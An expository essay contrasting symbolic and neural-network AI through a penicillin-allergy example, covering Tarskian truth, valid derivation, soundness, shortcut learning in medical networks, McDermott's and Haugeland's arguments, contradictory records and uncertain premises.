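# Truth-preservation and performance as standards for symbolic and connectionist AI

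## Two kinds of AI system and two standards for a right answer

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has produced two broad kinds of system. A symbolic system stores knowledge as structured expressions, such as sentences of a formal language, and derives new ones by explicit rules. A connectionist system, or neural network, consists of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths usually come from training on examples. Builders of symbolic systems have mostly wanted truth-preserving inferences, in which the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Neural network builders have mostly judged their systems by end-to-end performance, meaning the quality of the final outputs on a task, regardless of the intermediate steps.

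Truth-preservation and performance measure different things, so a system can do well on one standard and badly on the other, as a small medical example shows.

### Ann and the amoxicillin

A doctor wants to know whether Ann may be given amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. The first program she consults contains a rule base, a stock of facts and rules. Three entries matter:

- Ann is allergic to penicillins.
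- Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- Nobody allergic to a drug class may be given a member of it.

Each entry expresses a proposition, something that is either true or false. The last one is also a rule, which lets the program add a new statement when it already has certain others. Written with variables, the rule applies to any person x, drug class c and drug d: if x is allergic to c, and d belongs to c, then x may not be given d. The program searches for stored facts that fit the two conditions. "Ann is allergic to penicillins" fits the first, where x is Ann and c is penicillins. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" fits the second, where d is amoxicillin and c is again penicillins. The program therefore adds "Ann may not be given amoxicillin".

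Hospitals run programs much like this one. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found that most drug allergy checkers use databases of rules. The basic ones raise an alert when the prescribed drug is on the patient's allergy list, or when a rule links it to a listed drug. More complex ones also use facts such as earlier doses that the patient tolerated.

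The second program is a neural network trained on past prescriptions. Each of its units works roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and usually squeezes the sum into a range such as 0 to 1. In an invented example, a single unit has three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. A positive test for streptococcus has weight +2, an earlier course of amoxicillin +1, and a recorded penicillin allergy −5. Ann has tested positive, has never had amoxicillin, and has a recorded allergy, so the sum s is 2 − 5 = −3. A common squeezing function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns −3 into a score of about 0.05. Without the allergy entry, the sum would be 2 and the score 0.88. If the hospital reads scores above 0.5 as "yes", Ann's answer is "no". A real network has many units in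 layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

Nobody writes these weights in by hand. Training begins with random weights and a large set of examples, each with a label, the answer that the network should give for it. Here the label is whether the doctor in that past case prescribed amoxicillin. An algorithm compares the network's output with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer, and it repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then run the network on a test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training, to see how it does on patients it has not been fitted to. (What a doctor prescribed and what was safe for the patient can differ, so the labels may themselves be wrong.)

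Networks like this one also exist. *ClinicNet* (2020) describes networks trained on the records of 57,624 Stanford patients, one of which recommends clinical orders from a list of 1,639 items. The paper compares that network's recommendations with technical baselines and existing practice, using several statistical measures of how well the outputs matched what doctors had ordered.

### Valid but wrong, right for a bad reason

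The answer for Ann follows from the rule base, and reading the three entries and the rule is enough to confirm this without examining her. Measuring how often such answers are right requires a group of patients and some independent way of finding out which of them can safely have the drug.

Suppose Ann's allergy record is wrong. Every step of the derivation is still correct. But if she has no other reason to avoid amoxicillin, the conclusion is false, and she goes without a drug she could have had.

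*Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* (Porter, Roleston and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% of patients with a penicillin allergy on record turn out not to be allergic when formally assessed, and that England alone probably has more than 3.5 million adults with a mistaken record. Often somebody mistook a symptom of the infection, or a side effect that did not involve the immune system, for an allergic reaction. The proportion of false records varies with the place and the drugs. *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy*, a multicentre study in Catalonia, found that 74.3% of records were false for beta-lactams, the wider family that includes penicillins. Corrections do not always last. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose skin tests for penicillin allergy were negative. Of 55 who returned to the medical centre within the year, 20 had the allergy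 put back on their records without proper grounds.

The general rule can be wrong, as well as the particular fact. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that one Alabama hospital's checker raised in 2023. Only 9.7% concerned the same drug that was on the patient's allergy list. The others came from a link between two different drugs through a shared class or allergen group, like the link that takes the program from "penicillins" to "amoxicillin". In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded. If these patients tolerated it, as Masud and colleagues presume, then in about half the alerts the checker correctly derived a warning from premises that did not fit the patient.

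Suppose training had left the network's allergy entry with a weight of 0 and put −5 on a different input, "the patient is on ward 7", because ward 7 belongs to the allergy clinic and its patients seldom get amoxicillin. Ann is on ward 7, so the sum is still −3 and the score still 0.05. If she is allergic, the answer is right. But if she moved to ward 6, the score would rise to 0.88 with her allergy unchanged. A test set from the same hospital would probably not reveal the problem, since most allergic patients in it would also be on ward 7. Both versions of the network do the arithmetic correctly, but correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that truths about Ann lead to a true conclusion about what she can safely take.

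Researchers have found this in real networks by removing the part of the input that ought to matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with a rectangle around the lungs cut out. For pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74. (The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray were enough for 0.60, so what remained of the images also contributed. Networks trained on whole X-rays even did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone. But this depends on the data. For glaucoma, diagnosed from eye photographs with the optic disc cut out, the AUC fell to 0.58 with one mask and 0.44 with another, near the 0.5 one would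 hope for.

Large language models, networks trained to predict text, can also answer without the evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying medical image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, where chance is 20%. Some of the surplus over chance evidently came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%, even though the correct answer should have been easier to spot. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it mostly declined to answer. It had the fewest right answers of the models tested, although it was arguably the only one to respond sensibly.

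Newer models still have this problem. In the single-author preprint *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) digitally erased lesions from medical images and asked the same question as before, such as whether there is a polyp. Nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. A question that names a polyp makes "yes" a more likely answer whatever the image shows, and on an unedited image that "yes" would count as correct. However, two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so the erasure often left something to see, or seemed to. For colonoscopy images, where the physicians' readings give better evidence that the erasure worked, the models still reported 45% of the erased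 polyps.

### A short history

Both kinds of system go back to the 1950s. Zhang (2023), in *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, dates the first theorem-proving program to 1954, when the logician Martin Davis wrote one for an early computer in Princeton. Soon afterwards Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon later proposed that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt instead developed the perceptron, a simple network that he trained to tell patterns apart. He thought it was easier to build a physical system and then study its behaviour than to write the desired behaviour down as axioms and design a system to fit. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988),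 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, contrast the two programmes: "One utilized logic; the other, statistics." Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons in 1969, and by 1970 little was left of network research. Symbolic researchers moved on to expert systems, which held specialists' knowledge as rules. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, and MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules. But the knowledge was laborious to collect and update, the programs coped badly with cases outside their domain, and by the end of the 1980s expert systems were out of fashion.

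Networks had meanwhile come back. Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned perceptrons with a single layer, and backpropagation, the weight-adjusting procedure described above, made it possible to train networks with more layers between input and output. Paul Werbos had shown this in a 1974 doctoral thesis that few people noticed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators gathered the new work in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which included a network that produced the past tenses of 460 English verbs and did fairly well on verbs outside its training set. Computers were still too slow for large networks, and the wider breakthrough came only around 2012, with bigger data sets and graphics processors. Networks of many layers ("deep learning") then became the dominant method in image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. Language models came out of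 the same line of research. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman reported on a small network that predicted the next word in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. Today's models are first trained on the same task, using a large part of all written text. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public in 2022.

### How loosely kinds and standards pair up

In this history, symbolic systems tend to use logic and networks tend to use statistics, but there are exceptions on both sides.

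People often score symbolic programs on performance. MYCIN became known for how it compared with doctors, doing about as well as some experts and considerably better than junior physicians. Its inferences were not all truth-preserving, since it attached numerical degrees of certainty to its conclusions. Hospitals likewise judge allergy checkers by results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 95% of drug-allergy alerts, and that reviewers considered 63.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. A program can therefore derive every alert correctly and still score poorly on usefulness. But overrides alone are a weak measure of error. At the Alabama hospital, clinicians dismissed 98.9% of the alerts, and Masud and colleagues suspect that some did so out of habit, without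 considering the warning.

The two kinds can overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some connectionists hold that the brain is a neural network that carries out symbolic processing at a higher level of description. Some hybrid designs also build symbolic elements into networks.

Finally, some properties of networks can be proved. In an early example, Minsky and Papert proved that a one-layer perceptron cannot tell whether the number of active points in its input is odd or even without an absurdly large apparatus. Properties of a particular network with particular weights can also be proved. Take Ann's single unit in its first version, with weights +2, +1 and −5. When the allergy entry is 1, the other two inputs can add at most 3, so the sum is never above −2 and the score never above 0.12. We therefore know, without a test set, that the unit cannot output "yes" for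 any patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The proof does not show whether the record is correct. It is easy because, with three inputs, fixing the allergy entry leaves only four cases to check. Proving the same kind of property for a network with millions of weights is a hard computational problem.

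## Truth and truth-preserving inference in symbolic systems

Ann's rule base leads to the conclusion that she must not be given amoxicillin. Saying exactly in what sense this conclusion follows first requires a definition of truth for the sentences the program stores. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published definitions of this kind for several formal languages in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, the version in use today goes back to a 1956 paper by Tarski and Robert Vaught, and it suits languages whose names and predicates have no meaning until someone assigns them one. This approach, commonly called Tarskian semantics, defines when a sentence is true in terms of what its parts denote, or stand for.

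### Truth in a small language

The language for Ann's case needs three names (ann, penicillins, amoxicillin) and three predicates, which are symbols for relations:

- Allergic(x, c): person x is allergic to drug class c.
- Member(d, c): drug d belongs to class c.
- MayHave(x, d): person x may have drug d.

The letters x, c and d are variables, which name nothing in particular. A predicate with its places filled is an atomic formula, and three logical symbols turn shorter formulas into longer ones: ¬ for "not", & for "and", and ∀ for "for all". A formula is a sentence when a "for all" covers every variable in it, so ∀x MayHave(x, amoxicillin) is a sentence and MayHave(x, amoxicillin) is not. Other connectives can be abbreviations, as "if F, then G" is for ¬(F & ¬G). Logicians call such a language first-order because "for all" ranges over objects, not relations.

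An interpretation gives the symbols their meanings. It consists of a domain (the collection of objects under discussion), an object from the domain for each name, and for each predicate the pairs of objects to which it applies. Take a domain of four objects: the patients Ann and Ben, the drug amoxicillin, and the class of penicillins. The three names denote what one would expect. Allergic applies only to the pair (Ann, penicillins), Member only to (amoxicillin, penicillins), and MayHave only to (Ben, amoxicillin). Four clauses then settle the truth of every sentence in the language:

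- An atomic sentence is true when its predicate applies to the objects that its names denote, in that order.
- ¬F is true when F is not true.
- F & G is true when F is true and G is true.
- ∀x F is true when F is true whichever object in the domain x stands for.

MayHave does not apply to the pair (Ann, amoxicillin), so MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) is false, and ¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) is true by the clause for "not".

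The clause for "for all" raises a difficulty. In ∀x ¬MayHave(x, amoxicillin), the part after ∀x is neither true nor false by itself, because x doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Tarski therefore started with the more general notion of satisfaction, which is truth relative to an assignment of objects to the variables. ¬MayHave(x, amoxicillin) is true relative to an assignment that gives Ann to x, but false relative to one that gives Ben to x, so the whole sentence is false here. To cover sentences with several "for all"s in a row, the exact clause is that ∀x F is true relative to an assignment if F is true relative to every assignment that differs from it at most in what it gives to x. A complete sentence has no open variables, so its truth doesn't depend on the starting assignment, and we can simply call it true or false.

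The hospital's general rule now looks like this:

∀x ∀c ∀d ¬((Allergic(x, c) & Member(d, c)) & MayHave(x, d))

The rule is true only if no person, class and drug satisfy all three relations at once. Four objects and three variables give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible assignments. Only the assignment of Ann to x, penicillins to c and amoxicillin to d makes both Allergic(x, c) and Member(d, c) true. MayHave(x, d) is false for that assignment, so the rule is true under this interpretation. If MayHave also applied to (Ann, amoxicillin), the rule would be false.

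Tarski's test for a definition of truth like this one is whether it lets us prove an equivalence for every sentence of the language, such as: "¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin)" is true if and only if Ann may not have amoxicillin. A few clauses have to yield infinitely many of these equivalences, even though each one looks trivial. The definition is written in English, outside the language it covers. Tarski concluded that a definition of truth always needs a richer language than the one it is about, because a language that can describe the truth of its own sentences runs into the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

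The clauses presuppose that "ann" denotes Ann. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) argued that Tarski had reduced the truth of sentences to the denotation of their parts but had not explained denotation itself. Tarski avoided words like "denotes" in his definitions by translating each name and predicate into the language of the definition, but a correct translation must already pick out the same things as the original. Field still thought the reduction was important, and it is enough for studying inference. The gap matters in practice for a hospital. If two patients are called Ann, the definition works equally well whichever of them the name denotes. Clerks and wristbands connect the record to the right woman, and if they mix up the two patients, nothing in the program changes.

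### Entailment and a derivation line by line

Some premises entail a conclusion when every interpretation that makes all the premises true makes the conclusion true as well. The argument from those premises to that conclusion is then valid. "Every interpretation" includes bizarre ones, and since there are infinitely many, nobody can check them one at a time. A proof system gets round this with rules that apply to the written form of sentences. The derivation for Ann uses three rules from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000):

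| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allergic(ann, penicillins) | Premise |
| 2 | Member(amoxicillin, penicillins) | Premise |
| 3 | ∀x ∀c ∀d ¬((Allergic(x, c) & Member(d, c)) & MayHave(x, d)) | Premise |
| 4 | ¬((Allergic(ann, penicillins) & Member(amoxicillin, penicillins)) & MayHave(ann, amoxicillin)) | From 3, with names in place of the variables |
| 5 | MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) | Assumption, for the sake of argument |
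| 6 | Allergic(ann, penicillins) & Member(amoxicillin, penicillins) | From 1 and 2, joined by "and" |
| 7 | (Allergic(ann, penicillins) & Member(amoxicillin, penicillins)) & MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) | From 6 and 5, joined by "and" |
| 8 | ¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) | Line 7 contradicts line 4, so the assumption in line 5 goes |

One can also show directly that no interpretation makes the three premises true and the conclusion false. Suppose some interpretation did, and let A, P and M be the objects it assigns to the names ann, penicillins and amoxicillin. Then Allergic applies to (A, P) because Allergic(ann, penicillins) is true, and Member applies to (M, P) because Member(amoxicillin, penicillins) is true. MayHave applies to (A, M) because the conclusion, ¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin), is false. So all three relations hold when x is A, c is P and d is M. The general rule excludes this, so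 the rule would be false, which contradicts the supposition that all three premises are true.

This reasoning does not depend on Ann being a patient. The symbols can instead be interpreted over the whole numbers, with ann denoting 1, penicillins 2 and amoxicillin 3. Allergic(x, c) then means "x is less than c", Member(d, c) means "d is greater than c", and MayHave(x, d) means "x equals d". The premises become 1 < 2, 3 > 2, and the statement that no number below c equals a number above c, all of which are true. The conclusion becomes 1 ≠ 3, which is also true.

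An argument is invalid if even one interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Suppose a doctor adds the premise that doxycycline, another antibiotic, is not a penicillin, and infers that Ann may have it. If MayHave applies to no pair and everything else is unchanged, the premises are still true. Ann is allergic to penicillins, doxycycline is not one of them, and the general rule holds because it only states which drugs patients may not have. But "Ann may have doxycycline" is false. The same interpretation shows that no conclusion that a patient may have a drug follows from these premises. An allergy checker with this rule base can correctly derive prohibitions, but when it raises no alert, it has not derived that the drug is safe.

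### Soundness and completeness of the rules

A proof system is sound if its rules derive only what the premises entail. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College outline the usual proof of soundness for a simpler logic without names or "for all", using induction on the length of the derivation. Suppose that in every derivation of n lines, each line is true whenever the assumptions behind it are true. An additional line must come from earlier lines by one of the rules, so if each rule preserves truth, the same holds for every derivation of n + 1 lines.

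The remaining step is to check the rules against the truth clauses. If F and G are both true under an interpretation, the clause for "and" makes F & G true, which justifies lines 6 and 7. If ∀x F is true, F is true of every object in the domain, including whichever one "ann" denotes, so replacing the variable with a name preserves truth. The rule for "not" applies when an assumption, together with some premises, leads to both a sentence and its negation. No interpretation makes a sentence and its negation both true, so none can make the assumption and those premises all true. Any interpretation that makes the premises true must therefore make the assumption false.

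A system is complete if its rules can derive everything the premises entail, which is the converse of soundness. If we removed the rule for "not" that produced line 8, the remaining rules would still be sound. But they could only substitute names, join sentences with "and", and split such pairs, so they could not derive ¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) from the three premises, and the system would be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the full system of classical first-order logic is both sound and complete, so a sentence can be derived from premises exactly when they entail it.

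"Complete" has a different meaning in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no consistent formalisation of arithmetic can prove every true sentence about the numbers. The rules of logic still derive everything that the axioms of arithmetic entail, but those axioms do not entail every arithmetical truth.

### Valid arguments, true premises and sound systems

Logicians call an argument sound only when it is valid and all its premises are true. If the allergy record is mistaken, the argument in the table is valid but unsound. The argument about doxycycline is invalid. Its premises may all be true, and Ann may tolerate doxycycline, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

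The soundness of a proof system, by contrast, has nothing to do with Ann. It is a property of the rules, covering every derivation that anyone could make with them, from true premises or false ones. An unsound system can even produce a valid argument by luck. Imagine a system with one rule, which allows any sentence to follow from any others. It derives ¬MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) from the three premises, and they do entail it. It also derives MayHave(ann, amoxicillin) from the same premises. (The system is complete, for what that is worth.)

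Logicians can prove once and for all that a set of rules is sound, using only the truth clauses. A reader can then confirm that a particular argument is valid by checking its derivation line by line. Checking whether the premises are true requires an allergist and a pharmacologist. The conclusion is certain to be true only if the argument is valid and its premises are true, and a sound proof system guarantees only validity.

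### The semantic engine

A computer has no access to these meanings. When Ann's program combines "Ann is allergic to penicillins" with "amoxicillin is a penicillin", it checks that the same string of characters appears in the second place of both. If somebody replaced "penicillins" with "k7" throughout the rule base, the program would take the same steps. Its conclusions still fit what the symbols mean to the hospital.

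Haugeland (1981) begins his explanation in *Semantic engines* with the idea of a formal system. Like a game, a formal system has tokens, a starting position, and rules for which moves are legal. In chess, a finite check of the board settles whether a move is legal, and nothing outside the game affects this. Algebra and logic are also formal systems. Their starting positions are axioms, and a legal move adds another formula. A computer is an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves without a player.

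One can also interpret the tokens so that each complete formula makes a true or false claim. When the axioms are true under this interpretation and the rules preserve truth, Haugeland writes, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." He calls such a machine a semantic engine, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Truth-preservation in Haugeland's sense requires that truth be preserved under one chosen interpretation, whereas entailment requires it under all of them. This difference affects how one builds a program. A programmer could delete the general rule from Ann's stored sentences and instead have the machinery add ¬MayHave(x, d) whenever Allergic(x, c) and Member(d, c) are in memory. The outputs would be the same, but the new step would preserve truth only if the medical generalisation is correct, while the steps in the table preserve truth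 whatever the predicates mean. If the generalisation stays among the premises, a doctor can read and dispute it.

Haugeland illustrates the role of interpretation with an imaginary machine that prints ordinary digits and arithmetical signs in what looks like a random order. Perhaps the output is in code, with "1" standing for "equals", "=" for a digit, and so on. There are more than a trillion ways of matching the fifteen tokens with the fifteen usual meanings. Two of them turn the same outputs into these equations:

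| Output | One decoding | Another decoding |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The decoding in the right-hand column makes every output true and helps us predict the next token. If the machine prints "7 4 0 1", which decodes to "9 − 6 =", we can expect the next token to be "×", which stands for three. Haugeland takes this as good evidence that the decoding captures a real relation between the tokens and numbers. But true interpretations are not always so rare. Ann's three premises, for example, came out true when their subject was the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A small rule base is true under a great many interpretations, and a semantic engine preserves truth under all of them equally. The hospital's rule base is about patients because of how people use the program, as we would expect from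 Field's point about denotation.

Haugeland thought intelligence required more than preserving truth. Sound rules also allow a system to derive from Ann's premises that "Ann is allergic to penicillins and Ann is allergic to penicillins", then the same claim repeated three times, and so on without end. Soundness doesn't determine which truth to derive next. Haugeland calls this the control problem and considers it the hard part of programming chess, where a player typically has 30 to 35 legal moves. The usual solution is a heuristic, or rule of thumb, such as "never trade your queen for a pawn", but a machine can lose a game because it followed such a rule correctly.

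Conversation raises another problem for truth-preservation, because questions and commands are neither true nor false, and a true statement can be a useless reply. If a system is asked for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is wrong, but it makes more sense as an answer than "2 + 7 = 9", which is true but irrelevant. Haugeland suggests, half seriously, that the rules should preserve "nonasininity", but admits that nobody knows how to define it.

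### McDermott's case for denotation in AI

The AI researcher Drew McDermott wanted his colleagues to adopt Tarskian semantics for a more practical reason. Many programs of the 1970s stored knowledge in notations their designers had invented, and often nobody had specified what the expressions denoted. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) proposed that designers ask, before adding any symbol or rule, whether the symbol denotes something definite and whether the rule is true. He thought these questions were useful even for programs that were too large or changed too often for a soundness proof.

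He tries them out on a notation for describing the movement of objects. The expression PTRANS, for physical transfer, is true when an agent x has at some time moved an object y from place u to place v. Another expression is true when y has at some time been at v. One possible rule is to infer the second expression from the first, which is sound given what the expressions denote.

The other rule is meant to capture the idea that nothing moves unless somebody moves it. Under this rule, if y has been somewhere other than v, and x has not transferred y to v, then y is not at v. "At v" covers any time, so "not at v" means that y has never been at v and never will be. A vase that a potter makes in a workshop and later sends to a museum is a counterexample. It has been at the museum and nobody ever transferred it to the workshop, so the rule wrongly implies that it was never at the workshop.

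McDermott says the failure occurs because nothing relates the transfer and the object's position in time. He takes this as a strong sign that the language needs expressions for particular times and events. A designer could then write that if y is at one place and later at a different place v, somebody transferred it to v in between. This rule may also be false, since a ball can roll downhill on its own, but the designer can now see what the rule means and look for exceptions.

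The other main example is SHOW, a symbol whose denotation nobody had settled. AMORD, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran rules forwards, so given "a → b" it inferred b once it had inferred a. Users defined SHOW to make it work backwards from a goal. Roughly, (SHOW p) seems to mean that the system is currently interested in whether p is true. This reading breaks down when p contains a variable. If the system is trying to show that X is on a certain block, the reading implies that it is interested, for every object, in whether that object is on the block, which McDermott found doubtful.

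McDermott then imagines an insurance company with the rule "if the goal is to show John Doe's health, cancel his policy". An employee asks the database whose health is bad, which creates the goal (SHOW (HEALTH Z BAD)). The variable Z can match any name, including John Doe's, so the rule fires and John loses his policy although nobody asked about him. "This is not just unfair, it is unsound," McDermott comments. The unsound step is the one from an interest in who is ill to an interest in John Doe, since cancelling a policy is an action and can't be true or false. Because SHOW had no fixed meaning, no one could have identified that step as a mistake in advance. McDermott did not consider AMORD worthless, and most of it had a clear semantics, but where SHOW was involved, only the user's caution kept the system from producing nonsense.

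### Whether it is enough that a system works

McDermott expected some colleagues to ask why an inference system should be sound when in the long run the only criterion is whether it "works". They might add that practical programs never derive everything they could, so there is little point in demanding a complete semantics. (Paul Smolensky later went further and proposed that success should take over the role of truth in connectionist systems.) McDermott replied that people must also be able to understand a system. If a program is incomplete, its designers should know in what ways and why. And since nobody ever finishes a practical program, its existing rules should remain correct as experts add new ones. He called programs with this property "additive".

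Tarski's framework supports much of the reply. Suppose every sentence in a rule base is true under the intended interpretation, the proof system is sound, and an expert adds another true sentence. All the premises are still true, so every conclusion the program can derive from them is true, including those that need both old and new sentences. Experts can therefore check each rule separately, which takes about 450 checks for a rule base the size of MYCIN's. If the meaning of the rules depends on how they interact, there are 101,025 pairs to consider, and a failure might involve more than two rules. Semantics also helps to describe what a program will miss. For example, an allergy checker that follows class memberships for at most two steps will miss a drug three steps away from the class on the patient's record.

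A defender of "works" can reply that people want correctness to survive additions because they want the program to go on working, and that they could instead rerun a set of test cases after every change. Tests also catch rules that an expert wrongly believes to be true. But they cover only the cases in the set, and AMORD would have passed any test in which nobody asked whose health was bad. The two checks find different errors, so McDermott's argument gives designers a good reason to supply a semantics, but not to test less.

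His prediction that large programs would probably collapse under their own weight without a good foundation has weaker support. He does not compare programs that have a semantics with programs that lack one, and by his own account AMORD and MYCIN both worked with a secure base and "patchwork" elsewhere. Neural networks have since grown very large without anyone assigning a denotation to each weight. They are not quite the programs he had in mind, because training changes the whole network rather than adding one rule at a time. His concern is still reasonable for a rule base that experts edit by hand.

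The reply's greatest weakness is its condition that the new rules be correct. In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, a property called monotonicity. This keeps old inferences valid, but it suits rules with exceptions poorly, as McDermott himself acknowledged. If you have car keys and petrol, and nothing rules it out, you can drive a few hundred miles. If you then learn that somebody has stolen your tyres, you should withdraw that conclusion, but in standard logic it still follows. Likewise, if an allergist tests Ann and finds no allergy, adding the result to the rule base leaves the derivation in the table intact, and it rules out amoxicillin until somebody deletes the old record. McDermott regarded this as a technical problem for semantics to solve, not an objection to semantics itself. He noted that programmers could already make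 systems handle "nothing rules it out", but the theory behind it still needed work.

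## What valid inference does not guarantee

If the hospital adds the allergist's finding to the rule base without deleting the old record, the premises will include both "Ann is allergic to penicillins" and "Ann is not allergic to penicillins". They still entail that she may not have amoxicillin. But in classical logic they also entail that she may have it, that Ben is allergic to latex, and every other sentence of the language.

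### Contradictory records

Write P for "Ann is allergic to penicillins" and Q for any unrelated sentence, such as "Ben is allergic to latex". Two ordinary rules lead from the contradiction to Q:

1. P (the old record)
2. ¬P (the allergist's finding)
3. P or Q (from 1, because an "or" sentence is true when at least one part is)
4. Q (from 3 and 2, because one of the two is true and it isn't P)

Any statement Q follows from the premises P and ¬P, a result logicians call explosion. It follows from the definition of entailment. No interpretation makes P and ¬P both true, so none can make the premises true and Q false. The rules are still sound, but soundness only concerns cases where all the premises are true, and here they can't be.

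The damage depends on the program. Ann's allergy checker only matches facts against the hospital's rule, so it would never form "P or Q" and would keep raising the same alert. A general theorem prover is more exposed. Many provers assume the negation of the goal and search for a contradiction, and if the premises already contain one, the search can succeed whatever the goal is. (A neural network with contradictory input simply computes some output.)

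One repair is to change the logic. Belnap (2019), in *How a Computer Should Think*, a reprint of a paper from 1977, proposes that one should sometimes use a logic with four values instead of two. The values stand for what a computer's sources have told it about a sentence A, which may differ from the facts:

| What the sources have told the computer | Value of A | Value of ¬A |
|---|---|---|
| Only that A is true | True | False |
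| Only that A is false | False | True |
| That A is true and that A is false | Both | Both |
| Nothing about A | Neither | Neither |

"A or B" counts as told true when at least one part does, and as told false when both parts do. An inference is acceptable if the conclusion counts as told true whenever all the premises do. In Ann's case P has the value Both, so P and ¬P each count as told true, and so does "P or Q". If no source has mentioned Ben and latex, Q has the value Neither and does not count as told true. The step to line 4 is therefore unacceptable, and Q, the claim about Ben, no longer follows from the contradiction about Ann.

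Under the four-valued rules, the computer cannot take this step even where its sources agree. Suppose Ben has a reaction during an operation, the surgeon records an allergy to latex or to the anaesthetic, and a test then rules out the anaesthetic. A doctor would conclude that Ben is allergic to latex. The rules do not allow this conclusion, because the same pattern of inference fails when the sources conflict about the anaesthetic. A doctor also can't tell from the value Both whether to prescribe.

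Networks of computers need more than four truth values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives reports from several four-valued computers. If one computer reports a sentence as True and another reports it as Both, the server can't represent that combination with four values. Allowing every combination of the four gives 2⁴ = 16 values. *Belnap-Dunn Logic and Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases with Null Values* (Middelburg, 2023) applies an extended version of the original four-valued logic to databases with conflicting and missing entries.

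The AI researcher Jon Doyle described a different repair, truth maintenance, in 1979. The program keeps classical rules but stores each conclusion with its reasons. "Ann may not have amoxicillin" would carry a note that it depends on her allergy record, the drug's class and the general rule. When the allergist's finding contradicts the record, the program can withdraw the record and everything that depended on it. If Ann also had an unrelated condition that ruled out amoxicillin, the prohibition would stay because it would still have a reason.

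This requires extra bookkeeping, and somebody has to decide which premise to remove. Logic shows only that the old record and the new finding cannot both be true. The hospital must supply a policy for choosing between them, such as trusting the more recent entry, or the allergist over the clerk. If it chooses badly, the program will keep a set of statements that are consistent but false.

### Uncertain premises

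Most of what a hospital knows about its patients is neither certain nor contradictory, only probable. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much certainty a valid argument passes on to its conclusion. Let the uncertainty u of a sentence be the probability that it is false, so a sentence with probability 0.99 has uncertainty 0.01. Adams showed that for a valid argument from premises P₁ to Pₙ to a conclusion C,

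u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ).

If an argument is valid and its conclusion C is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that C is false therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false, which can't exceed the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

If a valid argument has ten premises, each with probability 0.99, their uncertainties add up to 0.10, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With a hundred such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion's probability can be as low as 0. For example, in a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, the claim that a particular ticket will lose has probability 0.99. Together, the hundred claims of this kind entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

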